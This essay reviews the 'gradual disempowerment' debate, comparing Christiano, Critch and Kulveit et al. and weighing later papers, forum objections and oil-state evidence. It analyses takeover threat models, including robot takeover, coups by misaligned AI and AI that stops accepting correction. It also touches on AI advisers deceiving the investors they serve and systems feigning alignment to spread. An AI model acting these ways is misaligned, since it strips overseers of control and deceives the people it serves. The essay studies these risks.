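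This is more of a plan than the January paper offers, but its second part would work only for a limited time. Drago and Laine admit that fewer and fewer people will be able to compete with AI, however good their tools are. Eventually, people's main role would be to own and direct AI systems, and Millidge argues that people in that position would gradually lose control.

### Duvenaud's interview

The January 2025 paper argued that states would stop needing their citizens. Duvenaud went further in a conversation with 80,000 Hours on 21 August 2025, released in January 2026 as *David Duvenaud on why 'aligned AI' would still kill democracy*. He argued that states would come to see their citizens as a threat.

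If a government payment is everyone's only income, the way to get richer is to campaign for a bigger payment for your own group. Duvenaud argued that governments can tolerate road blockades today because most people have to go to work. He thought that if 30% or 40% of the population had nothing else to do, the state would collapse unless it restricted protest. Any party in power would face the same pressure, whatever it had promised voters. Pensioners are a reason to doubt this, because many already live on state payments and have plenty of free time, yet they mostly vote and write letters rather than block roads.

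Duvenaud called honest AI advisers the biggest reason for hope, since they could warn people of what was coming. But people have often foreseen a disaster and failed to prevent it, as before the First World War. Governments might also keep the best systems for themselves and allow citizens only versions that refuse to help organise an effective protest.

He expected the first years to be pleasant for most people, with cheap goods and luxury apartments. The frightening part would come after the economy had doubled many times and land or energy had become scarce again. A family's acre might then be able to support millions of simulated minds, and others might call it "criminally decadent" to use the land for a few humans.

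Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, objected that humans would surely have negotiated a permanent share of the Earth by then, a trivial concession from machines with the whole solar system to use. Duvenaud asked who could make such a promise. A single city government can protect a forest where monkeys live, but without one, each neighbour at the forest's edge gains by clearing a little more. He concluded that a good outcome probably requires strong global coordination, which people have to establish while they still have influence.

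Duvenaud admitted that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans would not keep at least a small income forever. He still put the chance of doom by 2100 at 70% to 80%, counting sudden disasters as well as gradual ones. By doom he meant that almost everything he values has been destroyed, whether or not anyone survives. In the future he considers most likely, disempowerment is gradual only at first. People lose touch with their governments and machines take over much of the army, and then a coup or a misaligned AI system quickly takes the power people have left.

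## The 2025 claims set beside the 2019 and 2021 texts

Christiano's 2019 story closely resembles the future Duvenaud considers most likely, in which people lose influence slowly and then suddenly. But Kulveit and colleagues write in their January 2025 paper that Christiano "makes the case that sudden disempowerment is unlikely". A commenter on LessWrong corrected them. Christiano does begin *What failure looks like* by rejecting the idea that one powerful system will surprise its makers and quickly gain a decisive advantage. But Part II describes "a rapid phase transition" to a world where "humans totally lose control". He doubted that AI would become powerful without warning, which is compatible with a sudden loss of control to systems that everyone already knows are powerful.

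The Vox journalist who summarised Part I in 2019 also missed how violently the story ends. If anything, the mistake in the 2025 paper understates its novelty, because it makes Christiano look like a closer forerunner than he was.

Kulveit and colleagues are more accurate about Critch and Russell, whose category "diffusion of responsibility" they say matches their own scenario. Critch and Russell's main story in that category, the production web, is close to what Kulveit and colleagues expect to happen to the economy. The match is looser for armies, tax systems and culture because the category's two stories barely cover them. *A gradual disempowerment reading list* points readers to the same category and describes Christiano's post as "a precursor to the gradual disempowerment thesis".

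The table compares eleven claims from the 2025 paper with Christiano's post and Critch's 2021 post. "Stated" means the post makes the claim outright. "Hinted" means it contains an example or phrase from which a reader could infer the claim.

| Claim in 2025 | *What failure looks like*, 2019 | *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Competition forces people to delegate | Hinted. People delegate repairs because the job "becomes too challenging for human reasoning" | Stated. "a strong competitive pressure for all companies to use it" |
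| Harm needs no single culprit | Stated. "the collective optimization of millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals" | Stated. "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause" |
| Cautious states fall behind | Stated. "they will rapidly fall behind economically and militarily" | Stated. Strict countries "end up loosening their regulatory stance, or fall behind" |
| Prosperity hides the loss | Stated. "People really will be getting richer for a while" | Stated. "essentially all humans are very pleased with this turn of events" |
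| Companies capture regulators and law | Stated, in two words: "capturing regulators" | Hinted. Homeowners get gifts "to deter them from regulatory opposition" |
| AI changes culture | Hinted. "increasingly convincing narratives about where the world is going" | Hinted. Automated organisations select news "to reinforce a positive view" of themselves |
| Institutions serve people because they need their labour | Lacked. The nearest phrase is about complexity: control depends "on a complicated system with lots of moving parts" | Hinted. "no further need for the companies to appease humans" |
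| Economy, culture and state weaken each other | Hinted. "the local shock is compounded into a larger disturbance" | Hinted. Governments cannot act "without engaging in civil war" |
| Remedies shift the burden | Hinted. Repair "requires its own trial and error" | Hinted. "tight couplings often require more tight couplings" |
| Aligned AI is not enough | Lacked. The problems arise "if we fail to solve intent alignment" | Stated. Aligning single systems "will not be enough to avert the process" |
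| People end up permanently without influence | Stated. "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory" | Stated, as extinction: "until humans can no longer survive" |

Neither post contains the claims about culture, human labour, systems that weaken each other, or remedies that shift the burden, so these are the most likely to be new.

### Claims the 2025 paper inherited

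The 2025 paper follows Critch on competition and adds that labour law makes human workers more expensive than machines, which speeds up the process he described. It is less definite than either post about the final state. Humans die out in Critch's story, and Christiano said in the comments that his own ends with a robot takeover. Kulveit and colleagues argue that humans would permanently lose influence and treat extinction as a possible result, so they need to prove less.

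The argument about regulators had gained examples before 2025. In 2023 Critch and Russell pointed out that people built the fossil fuel industry and now find it very hard to shut down or even regulate, because oil companies interfere with regulators. They said the same had been true of tobacco for many years. The 2025 paper also uses tobacco as an example, and adds that AI might draft laws that citizens cannot understand without AI.

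Critch had also said that aligned AI would not be enough. His list of precursors included a 2020 analysis from AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, which sums up one bad bargain as "Bob has a great business, AI gets the future". Bob lets an AI run his company because it makes him rich, and everyone else is worse off. But this bargain requires the AI to have bad aims, as well as Bob to be short-sighted. Critch later agreed that the production web would be implausible if people made much better progress on intent alignment.

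The 2025 paper makes no such concession. Kulveit gave one reason in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper. He expects a government's AI systems to serve the government as an institution rather than the people nominally in charge of it. He compared this to the British tax authority, which still collects revenue in the king's name, although the king can no longer spend it as kings could in the thirteenth century.

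Another commenter objected that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later monarchs knew the same could happen to them. The tax office does show that an institution can outgrow its nominal master, but its history looks more like a series of takeovers than a gradual loss. Still, the question of whom an aligned system serves adds a new argument for the old claim. In Critch's stories, the managers and boards clearly start out in charge of the software.

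### "No further need" and implicit alignment

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions look after people because they need people's work, which makes the institutions implicitly aligned. Critch's 2021 story sounds similar, because his companies become harmful once they have "no further need" to appease humans, but the order of events suggests that they please people because people could still shut them down. The companies replace their human workers within a few years and still go on supplying people with cheap goods. The share of their activity that benefits people shrinks only after their factories have become too widespread and well defended for anyone to stop them. In the fast version, homeowners receive free cars and yachts so that they will not support regulation.

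The difference affects when trouble can start. Suppose a mining company pays for a town's clinic and then replaces its miners with robots, while the town council can still withdraw its licence. The clinic is safe until the council loses its power if the company was paying for the council's goodwill, but it is in danger as soon as the robots arrive if the company was paying for healthy miners. On the second explanation, trouble can start long before any machine can defend itself, and people could look for early signs of it in payrolls and tax receipts.

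This explanation was not new in the case of companies. Alexander had applied it to a coffee plantation in 2014, and Critch and Russell to whole industries in 2023. Critch's 2021 post cites a 2020 report that he wrote with David Krueger, later a co-author of the 2025 paper. Critch says the report treats unemployment caused by automation as "a slippery slope toward automation-driven extinction". The idea that job losses could lead to extinction therefore predates "Gradual Disempowerment" by at least four years.

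The 2025 version explains more because it covers states as well as companies. It explains why a government without elections might still build schools, whereas Critch's phrase explains only why things go wrong at the end. It also adds a theory of when a government would be willing to tax the owners of machines and pay the workers, which Korinek and Stiglitz left out.

The 2025 argument may also solve a problem with Part I of Christiano's story. Readers had asked why people could never repair a world run on bad proxies, and by 2022 the best answer was that AI systems would resist. Kulveit and colleagues offer another answer. People repair institutions by voting, striking, suing and refusing orders, and several of these methods work less well when the institution does not need the people using them. For example, dockers cannot change a port's policy by striking if the port does not employ dockers.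 A slow failure could therefore, in principle, last even if no AI system resisted repair.

A commenter on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argued that if people remained economically indispensable, even fairly serious misalignment might not be catastrophic, because the systems in charge would have to keep people alive. Another person replied that even terrible governments have mostly not starved or killed a large fraction of their citizens. The Khmer Rouge was an exception. It killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's population or more in the 1970s while relying on Cambodians to grow its rice, which shows that rulers who depend on people's labour have a reason for restraint but can ignore it.

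Implicit alignment is therefore a borrowed explanation for companies but a largely new one for states. No earlier text in this debate used it to explain why societies have served people as well as they have, and the other new claims of 2025 depend heavily on it.

### Ideas without hosts

In the two older posts, machines affect culture by controlling what people hear. Christiano's voters believe false accounts of where their country is going. In Critch's fast version, the news is so favourable that some religious leaders call the automated organisations a miracle.

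The 2025 paper adds that if machines could carry ideas, an idea that kills or impoverishes its believers would no longer die out for lack of them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is sceptical about much of the paper but calls this "a great point". Hanson and Hendrycks had already written about customs and ideas that harm people, but those still had human hosts. Ideas without human hosts are the best case for a new mechanism in the 2025 paper, although the reasoning is the same as for labour: something that no longer depends on people is less likely to be good for them.

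One objection in the same notes is that if people still have most of the money, they decide what sells, and an ideology that recommends human extinction will sell badly. Kulveit replied that culture shapes what people want to buy. He also argued that influence does not require wealth, since anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan, many with almost no economic power, affect political debate among far richer Americans. That is a fair answer to the point about money, but those accounts succeed by attracting human readers, so they do not show that an idea can survive without human readers.

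### Why the connections would make things worse

Critch's fast story already contains most of the links between economy, culture and state. In it, rich automated organisations buy goodwill and shape the news, and governments respond slowly because everyone is happy. Kasirzadeh argued in 2024 that harms in separate areas make one another worse. The 2025 paper turned such cases into a general claim that when people lose influence in one area, they lose it in the others too.

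*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* points out that the connections would not obviously do harm. The economy, culture and state serve people fairly well today, and they might equally help one another continue to do so. One of the paper's defenders accepted that economic and cultural power are closely linked, but saw no reason both could not go wrong together.

In an invented model, people's influence over the economy and their influence over the state both start at 100, and each year both scores move to their average. The scores stay at 100, because the connection alone pushes them neither up nor down. If automation also removes 10% of the economic score each year, then after 14 years the economic score is about 46 and the state score is about 51, even though nobody has automated the state. The connection spreads the loss to the state but also slows it in the economy, since without the connection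 the economic score would have fallen to about 23 while the state score stayed at 100.

If the state rebuilt 10% of its own score every year, the two scores would settle at 90 and 110. The argument therefore needs a reason why repair would be slower than loss. The reason Kulveit and colleagues give is that the state is also coming to need people less. The claim about connections extends an older idea, and it is only as strong as the claim about labour.

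### Remedies that move dependence elsewhere

Both earlier authors noticed that repairs can backfire. In Christiano's story, people rely on more AI to fix bad proxies. He called efforts to suppress influence-seeking systems "immune systems", and feared that automated ones would become influence-seeking themselves. Critch mentioned "tightly coupled" systems, in which trouble in one part quickly reaches the others. People often patch such a system by adding more connections, which couples it even more tightly.

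In these examples, the remedy makes people depend more on machines, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe remedies that make people depend more on another human institution. If the state replaces lost wages with payments, people need the state to remain generous. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggested that people could live on investments instead. Kulveit answered that property is only as safe as the state that enforces it, so people would still depend more on the state.

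The critic asked why people would depend on the law more than they do today, when every savings account already relies on it. A reply on Kulveit's behalf was that a worker who loses her savings can still earn a wage, which limits the damage, while a pensioner who loses his pension may starve. Wages act as insurance against a failure of the state, and a society that lives on payments or dividends has given up that insurance.

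Neither Christiano nor Critch had made this specific claim. It is also useful to policymakers, who can ask what people would have left if a proposed safety net failed.

### What the 2025 paper left out

Measurable proxies are central to Christiano's Part I but marginal in the 2025 paper. The conference version of Kulveit and colleagues' paper keeps a general statement that AI may "amplify existing misalignments with human preferences" by optimising social systems more powerfully, but it lacks Christiano's contrast between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are hard to measure. Readers could use that contrast to predict where trouble would appear first. For example, reported life satisfaction should improve faster than people's lives. The 2025 paper makes no comparable prediction about which human interests would suffer first.

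The argument in "Gradual Disempowerment" depends less on how developers train AI than Christiano's 2019 account does. Several of Christiano's readers hoped that better systems would learn to pursue goals nobody can measure. If they do, much of the problem he describes in Part I disappears, but the 2025 argument still applies to a government that no longer needs its citizens' taxes.

The 2025 argument also doesn't depend on AI systems that seek influence. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* credits the paper with showing how people might lose power even if no AI seeks it, and compares one version to Christiano's Part I with "somewhat better alignment". Kulveit said the argument holds even if AI does what its developers want and approve of, and handles conflicts among their wishes tolerably well. The machines in Part I are much less aligned than that, since they include advisers that deceive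 the investors they work for.

Because the paper leaves out influence-seekers, it also lacks Christiano's explanation of how a slow decline could end abruptly. One co-author later acknowledged in a comment that the paper had not developed the relationship between gradual disempowerment and takeover. The co-author also said that the increased risk of takeover was a large part of why they were interested in the subject.

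The 2025 paper only partly retains Critch's control loops. His loop works like a thermostat, because competition replaces the most reckless company if a regulator closes it. Most of the loops in the 2025 paper instead reinforce a change, as when companies that profit from automation spend the money lobbying for more of it. A regulator who breaks a self-reinforcing loop early may need to act only once, whereas Critch's loop keeps undoing the regulator's work. His account therefore shows more clearly why reforms aimed at one company at a time may fail.

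"Gradual Disempowerment" has no equivalent of Critch's production web, with its management software, automated banks and factories that build factories. Critch's story was easy to attack because it was concrete. Christiano could go through it and ask at which point a company that served its shareholders would have refused to hand over the profits. Kulveit and colleagues describe pressures on companies, voters and officials in general, so a critic looking for the step that fails must first guess what the steps are.

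## Objections of 2025 and 2026: aligned AI would prevent it, and steps are missing

In the LessWrong comments on the 2025 paper, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt doubted that gradual disempowerment was plausible if developers solved single-single alignment and an obedient AI system cost little more than a disobedient one. He linked to comments in which Vanessa Kosoy and Paul Christiano had made the same point to Andrew Critch in 2021. Greenblatt said he had not read the paper in detail and worried that he was misunderstanding something.

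### What loyal advisers would prevent

Suppose everyone has an AI adviser that understands the world better than any human and does what its user wants. When a saver asks hers about the next thirty years, it answers that her government is coming to depend on a few AI companies and will probably stop paying her pension. She asks what she can do, and it tells her how to vote, where to move her money and who else has the same problem. Her adviser and theirs draft an agreement that afternoon. The prime minister and the opposition leader get similar warnings from their own advisers.

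People start out with nearly all the world's wealth and authority. On this view they would keep both, because few people ignore a trustworthy adviser who warns that a decision will ruin them, and those who take the advice give up too little to fall behind.

One commenter applied this to shareholders. Companies today mostly work for their owners, so if AI ran the companies, shareholders should still get most of the surplus, which they could spend on art or on filling the world with happy lizards. The commenter could not see how everyone would lose out at once. If people were starving while the government built gold statues to AI gods, the commenter argued, a politician could win an election by promising to stop.

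Some humans could still use obedient AI to take power from others. A general with a loyal robot army could abolish elections, for example. Greenblatt worried about this, but he thought it was a different scenario from the paper's and needed different remedies. A country can guard against such a general by controlling who may give the army orders, but that would not help if even the people at the top lose control, as Kulveit and colleagues fear.

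The commenter's case rested on several assumptions, including that there would be no hot global war. One of the paper's co-authors replied that serious disempowerment could happen even if none of these assumptions failed completely, but expected the one about AI rights to fail first. That would matter a great deal to shareholders, because an AI system that is allowed to own property can keep what it earns, and the surplus no longer has to go to a human owner.

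### How the co-authors replied

Kulveit answered, as he did elsewhere, that AI systems will mostly be loyal to institutions, which are less aligned with people than they seem. Although the saver has an adviser that works for her, the pension ministry's system works for the ministry and might advise officials on how to protect its budget, even if that means paying fewer pensions. Critch had not made this argument in 2021.

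But institutions consist of people, and a minister who dislikes the system's advice can give it different orders. Kulveit therefore has to explain why nobody inside can change the orders. Laws, budget rules and other departments' systems might prevent this, much as they limit ministers now. Voters can change laws, though, and they would have good advisers too.

David Duvenaud replied that the question is how much it costs people to coordinate. For the twenty companies polluting a river in the earlier example, an agreement is worth having if negotiating and policing it costs less than the £200 million they would lose in total without it. AI could make both cheaper. One commenter elsewhere pointed to a scenario in which American and Chinese AI systems jointly design a third system to enforce a treaty between them. But AI could also add thousands of new companies to the negotiations and give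 each better ways to cheat. Duvenaud improved on Critch's point about failed bargains by restating it as a question of cost, because Critch and Christiano had mostly argued about whether the bargain would fail at all.

David Krueger argued that slower, more careful groups lose to the others. This is Critch's argument about competition again.

Another commenter, who felt torn between the two sides, questioned what it means for an adviser to be loyal. In 2021 Christiano had judged loyalty by what the user really wants, but people's wishes conflict. A man may want to live to ninety but also want nobody to question his beliefs or tell him to worry. If his adviser always respects the second wish, he may die at sixty. The commenter proposed a "Law of Conservation of Wisdom", under which an AI system that satisfies unwise people does not make them wise.

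Developers could instead build advisers that favour the wishes people would endorse after careful thought. But such an adviser would change what its user wants, which would leave the user less in control. People who are not yet wise would also have to choose it over a more agreeable one. These two problems answer the objection better than Krueger's reply does, because they arise even if careful groups have no competitors. They are less convincing when the danger is immediate, since most people would want to hear that they were about to die.

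### A loss people suffer once and a loss that continues

Greenblatt assumed that alignment would be cheap, while Krueger assumed that care would cost enough to matter. What it does to people depends on whether they pay once or keep paying. Consider two groups of equal size, one under human control and one not. If the human-controlled group loses a share *c* of its resources once and then grows *d* per year more slowly, its size relative to its rival after *t* years is

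(1 − c) × e^(−dt)

A one-time cost might be the money a company spends making its AI systems trustworthy before using them, while a lasting cost might come from a rule that a person must approve every large contract.

| Cost to the human-controlled group | Relative size after 10 years | After 50 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single loss of 10% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Growth 0.2 points a year slower | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.82 |
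| Growth 2 points a year slower | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| A single loss of 10% and growth 2 points a year slower | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.12 |

A drag of 2 points a year does more damage than the single 10% loss after a little over five years.

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), published six months after *What failure looks like*, Christiano had argued that an important part of the harm would be a one-time loss. The assumption is that people with aligned AI and similar resources could do whatever a misaligned AI system could do to gain influence over the long-run future. The name comes from games such as Hex, where the second player cannot have a guaranteed way to win, because the first player could steal it.

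In Christiano's example, misaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and people have 99%. The AI spends everything on influencing the future, while people spend only a tenth of what they have on that and the rest on other things they care about. The AI then gets close to 10% of the influence. But the tenth that people invest can grow as fast as the AI's resources, so the AI gains this advantage only once. The majority might recover some of it by taxing savers.

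A reader of the 2025 paper extended this to people who ignore their AI advisers. They lose influence while those who listen keep theirs, so humanity suffers a one-time loss. The reader estimated that if only 1% of people listened, human influence over the future would fall a hundredfold. So a one-time loss can still be enormous, in this case equal to a drag of 2 percentage points a year for 230 years.

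Alignment may have a lasting cost because somebody has to keep checking the AI systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats alignment as maintenance. It argues that for any fixed amount of human oversight, there is a limit beyond which alignment decays unless institutions keep improving their ability to steer. A company that uses more AI agents every year therefore needs to keep increasing or improving its oversight, while a rival that leaves its agents unchecked saves the money. Having AI check AI is cheaper, but an automated auditor may share the blind spots of the system it audits. The paper also identifies three forces that could counter the decay, so it does not treat the decay as certain.

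Krueger's argument gets more direct support from *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), a mathematical model of how people and AI systems divide resources. If AI systems compete for human cooperation, they bid up the human share until the winner gains nothing by winning. Competition therefore helps people at first, unless the competitors are copies of one model and bargain as a single party. But if AI systems grow in proportion to the resources they keep, a system that cares less about people keeps more and grows faster. Even one such system with some resources is then enough to bring the human share down to a given low level, or below it, in a finite time. Roughly, this happens if the system cares so little about people that it would rather keep the next unit of resources than give it to them, even when their share is already that low.

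*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) examines what happens when people control which AI systems get copied. People penalise self-directed systems, so alignment spreads if this penalty reduces copying more than alignment does. In an invented example, alignment reduces a system's copies by 3% and the penalty reduces them by 10%, so aligned systems spread. But if a self-directed system can appear aligned while losing only 1% of its copies, it spreads faster than a truly aligned one. Once human control ends, the penalty disappears, but the truly aligned system still loses 3% of its copies in every generation unless people reward it in some other way.

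These models show how a lasting drag could arise, but they don't measure its size. A drag of 0.2 points a year and a drag of 2 points would both fit the argument that careful groups lose, but only an economy with the larger drag would lose most of its relative size within a lifetime.

### What the calculation omits

The formula describes only relative size. If the rival grows by 5% a year and the human-controlled group by 3%, people are twenty times richer after a century, but their group is only 14% of the rival's size.

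It also omits politics. People would start out ahead of uncontrolled AI. If their group began 99 times as large, a drag of 2 percentage points a year would take 230 years to make the two equal, which is plenty of time to tax or ban the rival. If AI speeds up the economy so much that the drag is 20 points a year, they would have 23 years. A shrinking group may also lose control of the legislature well before the two are equal.

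People who own the rival's companies get richer as it grows. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that people could live on their investments, and another asked whether they would earn as good a return as AI systems. If people earned 2 percentage points a year less and reinvested everything, the formula would also apply to their savings.

War can break the strategy-stealing assumption even between equals. In one commenter's example, player A values its own victory at 3, player B's victory at 2 and mutual destruction at 0. B values its own victory at 3 and any other outcome at 0. Starting with A, each player may surrender, pass or press a button that gives it a 60% chance of winning and a 40% chance of destroying both. If both pass, each has a 50% chance of winning.

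If A passes, B presses the button, because a 60% chance of winning is better than 50%. That outcome is worth only 1.2 to A, while pressing the button first is worth 1.8 and surrendering is worth 2, so A surrenders. Both sides have the same weapon, and A loses because it minds destruction more. People who care about survival might face an AI system that cares only about winning, but they would surrender only if they thought the AI's victory fairly good. If A valued B's victory at less than 1.8, it would press the button and accept a 40% chance that everyone dies.

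### Requests for one plausible story

The commenter who had imagined gold statues thought the paper needed "a simple caricature scenario" in which every step seemed plausible. The commenter wanted it to end with AI systems colonising the stars in pursuit of values no human endorses, while the remaining humans slowly starve. An ending with shareholders or dictators in charge would not be enough, because the commenter already found that believable. A single story of this kind had persuaded the commenter that another AI danger was real.

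Kulveit's follow-up post, *gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, describes how readers avoid the argument. In the shell game, people who study one part of society assume that another part will solve the problem. For example, an economist might assume that the state will redistribute income, while a political scientist assumes that a prosperous public will defend democracy.

One reader replied that the best way to end this back-and-forth would be to work through detailed examples. If someone said the state would handle it, the response would be to describe what the state might look like in five years. This reader had enjoyed the 2025 paper but found its examples small and local, and preferred the longer stories that Critch and Russell told in 2023. Another reader had tried to write such a story and thought the chance of anything even roughly like it happening was 0.1%. But an unlikely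 story can still be useful, as Critch's production web was.

Another participant in the discussion asked a harder question, which was how all humans could still die or permanently lose control if developers had solved alignment. The person who answered thought a few people would probably survive, but in a distorted form, because great power and luxury change what people want. They added that an obedient AI system would need a master wise enough not to ruin things with it, and they trusted nobody with that job. This is a reason to fear the people who control AI, a danger that Greenblatt had distinguished from the one in the paper.

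Another reader asked why gradual disempowerment had not already happened, since modern economies support many people who neither work nor pay much tax. One commenter answered that workers love some of those people. A tax official may have elderly parents, for example, and a soldier may have a disabled brother. If so, people who don't work are safe partly because people who do work run the institutions, and that protection would weaken as human employment fell. The same commenter pointed out that this protection has failed before, in genocides and eugenics programmes.

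Ozzie Gooen, who researches forecasting, criticised the 2019 and 2025 texts together. He called them "highly hand-wavy, speculative, and questionable", and saw no clear steps leading to disaster and no model of the critical factors. He could imagine many worlds in which AI systems handled complexity better than humans and life improved. Inequality might grow, he argued, but that would not mean humanity as a whole had lost control. He suspected the outcome depended on whether AI systems had large gaps in their understanding and whether people could control them. If so, he thought researchers should be able to name a benchmark, such as how well the most widely used AI service scores on a test of wisdom.

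One reader tried to supply the missing step with a scenario in which a company's owners tell an obedient AI system to run the company according to its constitution, which in practice means making money. They assume they can always tell the system to stop, but years later they discover that it has learned a great deal and no longer accepts correction. Gooen answered that a good AI system would forecast the results of such an order before anyone gave it. The reader replied that a few people would ignore the forecast or even welcome it. Gooen thought that if a few fools could destroy the world, sensible people would notice and make it less fragile. Such forecasts would help people avoid foolish orders, but they would do less to prevent the orders that concerned Critch, which benefit each company that gives them but are harmful in combination.

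A second reader told Gooen that people had already lost most of the control over their lives to policies and procedures, and that AI would only speed this up. Gooen asked for a measure that showed this loss. The reader had thought about it for decades without finding a satisfactory one, but refused to conclude that the loss was unimportant.

In late 2026, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* made some of the steps more exact by separating two conditions that the earlier texts often treat as one. People are permanently disempowered if they lose meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and also permanently lose every realistic way of regaining it. Dependence alone is not enough, because people routinely delegate decisions while keeping the power to change the rules. A hospital that relies on software to schedule its operations is not disempowered if it can change the schedule or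 replace the software.

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a single economic step in detail. In the model, an AI controller manages a group of firms and divides its capacity between useful work and a proxy. When controllers divert more capacity to the proxy, wages fall. A controller that manages a tiny share of the economy barely affects wages, while one that manages a large share counts more of the wage savings as a benefit to its clients. At a fixed level of risk, more diversion lowers output and leaves people worse off, because the firms' savings come out of workers' pay. This is the kind of step Gooen asked for, because it gives observers something to watch in the number of firms that rely on the same controller. The model explains lower wages and output, but explaining a permanent loss of control would require further steps.

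### Jedlička on resistance and conflict

In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences' Institute of Philosophy argues that the gradual accounts leave out the steps in which people resist. He examines the 2025 paper and Kasirzadeh's account of accumulating harms, and says that both include only feedback that makes matters worse. In his view, they extend present trends and assume that people's attitudes will stay the same, so society moves towards disaster without serious opposition.

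People's reactions to a prediction can affect whether it comes true. If enough customers believe their bank will fail, they withdraw their money and it does fail, even if it was sound. But if enough people believe that AI will take away their influence, they may organise to prevent it.

Jedlička's historical examples are the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Swing Riots of 1830 to 1834, in which farm workers destroyed threshing machines. His recent example is the Writers Guild of America, which in 2023 demanded rules on the use of AI. He expects resistance to grow, partly because the workers AI threatens are often skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise. Society could split between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs depend on AI companies, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost their jobs.

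Family life could also divide people over AI. Jedlička cites an experiment in which children grew attached within days to robots that could not speak, and turned to them for comfort when their mothers were away. Some people who grow up with such companions may defend AI, while others may rebel against a machine that watches them and tells them what to do.

He also doubts that disempowerment would be "global and permanent", as Kulveit and colleagues put it. The European Union protects workers strongly, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls the economy, so AI should spread differently there than in the United States. Single decisions can also have lasting effects. In 1846 the British Parliament settled a dispute over the width of railway tracks, with large technical and financial consequences.

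Jedlička calls the turning point a *social singularity*. It comes when people's responses to the AI they expect become powerful enough to change how companies and governments develop or use it. This could happen before AI matches humans, and might prevent it from doing so. He does not predict that resistance would win. A failed revolt could strengthen the existing order for decades, and events might unfold as the gradual accounts describe for a long time before an uprising interrupted them.

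Jedlička is right that the 2025 paper contains little about organised opposition, but it does include some helpful feedback. Kulveit and colleagues allow that a healthy government could correct a failing economy. Jedlička's examples do not answer their point that strikes and protests lose force once institutions no longer need the people involved. The film studios needed writers in 2023. The Luddites had less success, and Jedlička says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived. The examples are better evidence that people will resist than that resistance will still work once machines can do their jobs. People will probably have to act early to stop the process, and the best reason to think they could is Jedlička's point that they may act on expectations alone.

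Jedlička's argument about different regions has a similar gap. Christiano and Critch both expected cautious countries to fall behind, and Jedlička does not explain how a cautious region would avoid this.

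## What evidence has come in since January 2025

In January 2025, Kulveit and colleagues relied on two statistics about the American economy, political scientists' work on oil states, and the example of Sydney, a chatbot character that later models could imitate. They reported no new experiment. They also drew a curve in which future wages rise as machines take over the first tasks, then collapse before machines can do everything. Because they assumed that the share of tasks only people can do will fall to zero within a fixed time, the curve illustrates the danger but is not evidence for it.

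Consumer spending is about 70% of the economy and pay for labour about 60%, which shows how heavily the economy relies on people. But labour's share has stayed near 60% for more than a century, through tractors, assembly lines and computers, so a sceptic could expect it to stay there with AI as well. Neither figure explains why institutions serve people. To test implicit alignment, researchers need to compare governments or companies that differ in how much they need people, and oil has created some of these differences.

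### Oil and democracy

Oil states depend less on their citizens' work than other states do. Countries usually become more democratic as incomes rise, but the rich oil states of the Middle East had not. Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared many countries over time to test whether oil was the reason. He concluded that oil hinders democracy in the Middle East and elsewhere.

Such comparisons can mislead. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before it exported any oil, so oil may not be the reason it still is one. To address this problem, Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, compared each country with its own past, using data from 1800 to 2006. They found no systematic tendency for resource wealth to make countries less democratic. They also examined 53 states that relied on natural resources, and judged that the resources had helped democracy or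 made no difference in 45 of them.

Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, used the same data and reached a different conclusion. They pointed out that governments had little oil money to collect for most of those two centuries. No country produced $100 worth of oil per person (in 2007 dollars) before 1918, and only four did in 1949. Even then, a handful of international companies kept most of the profits from oil outside the West. Governments took over the oil industry in a wave of nationalisations that peaked between 1973 and 1976.

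The harm to democracy appeared after those takeovers, as it should if oil money does harm only when the government receives it. Between 1940 and 1980, countries above and below the $100 threshold became democracies at almost exactly the same rate. After 1980, those below it did so at more than twice the rate of those above it. With a threshold of $500, the difference was fivefold. Andersen and Ross also objected to the analysis of the 53 states because it had no comparison group. The oil states became slightly more democratic, but other states made much more progress in the same years.

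Andersen and Ross make the stronger case. A test that covers 1800 to 2006 mostly measures a period in which the supposed cause was absent. But their own result depends on about three decades and on a group of similar countries. Of the eleven states that were major producers in 1960 and remained so, six lie on the Persian Gulf. Comparing a country with its own past controls for lasting differences between countries, but the Gulf might have missed the democratic wave of the 1980s and 1990s for reasons other than oil. Treisman adds in *Oil and Democracy in Russia* that even a large rise in mineral income has had only a minor effect on the political system in countries with an established oil industry.

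### Would AI money work like oil money?

The oil studies are about whether autocracies become democracies. Kulveit and colleagues worry more that governments that serve people today might stop doing so. The studies provide little evidence about that, and Norway remained a democracy after it found oil.

Losing political influence is also different from becoming poor. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026), which uses oil states as an analogy for AI states, describes most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as living in "abject poverty". That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, where citizens have little say in government but receive free health care and schooling. If AI states turned out like the Gulf monarchies, their citizens would suffer much more relative than absolute disempowerment.

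AI revenue may also never reach the government. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026) models the 27 countries of the European Union, which tax wages more heavily than capital. In its main scenario, automation raises output by 12% but shifts income from wages to capital, and governments that keep expanding services to meet demand run larger deficits. In all but two of the countries, automating more of the public sector loses more in tax than it saves on staff. If foreign investors own all the new machines, budgets suffer even where governments do not expand services. The model leaves out unemployment, which would increase the deficits.

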